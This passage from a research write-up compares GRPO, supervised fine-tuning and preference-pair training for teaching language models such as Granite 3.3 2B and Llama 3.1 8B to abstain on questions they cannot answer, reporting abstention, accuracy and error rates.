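Pairs are still most clearly useful for introducing a response that the model never gives. Like PPO, GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples. Before training, Granite 3.3 2B abstained on 0.03% of problems in MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, even when the prompt allowed it. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention. After GRPO with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and still never abstained. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in KARL's first stage, it eliminated abstentions, and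 the second stage couldn't restore them.

Jha and colleagues tried to solve this with SFT. They replaced a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know", fine-tuned Granite on the result and then ran GRPO. The resulting model abstained on 39% of the MATH problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. Compared with the untrained model, this halved the errors and lowered accuracy by about 10 points, as Jha and colleagues report. Compared with GRPO alone, accuracy fell by 31 points, and the share of attempted answers that were correct fell from 66% to 57%. Using "I don't know" only for training problems the model had got wrong gave worse results, with 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the large share of abstentions in that training data, about 60%.

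Preference pairs might teach a model to abstain while suppressing fewer correct answers than SFT does, since DPO recovered many of the correct answers that SFT had suppressed in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. None of the GRPO studies trained a model on pairs first, so it is unknown whether this benefit would survive GRPO. The model would need only a little of this preparation, because one that abstains 8% of the time produces at least one abstention in about half of its groups of eight responses. With only an instruction in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B abstains 6% of the time on Natural Questions and 15% on CRAG, so it can start GRPO without any pairs.
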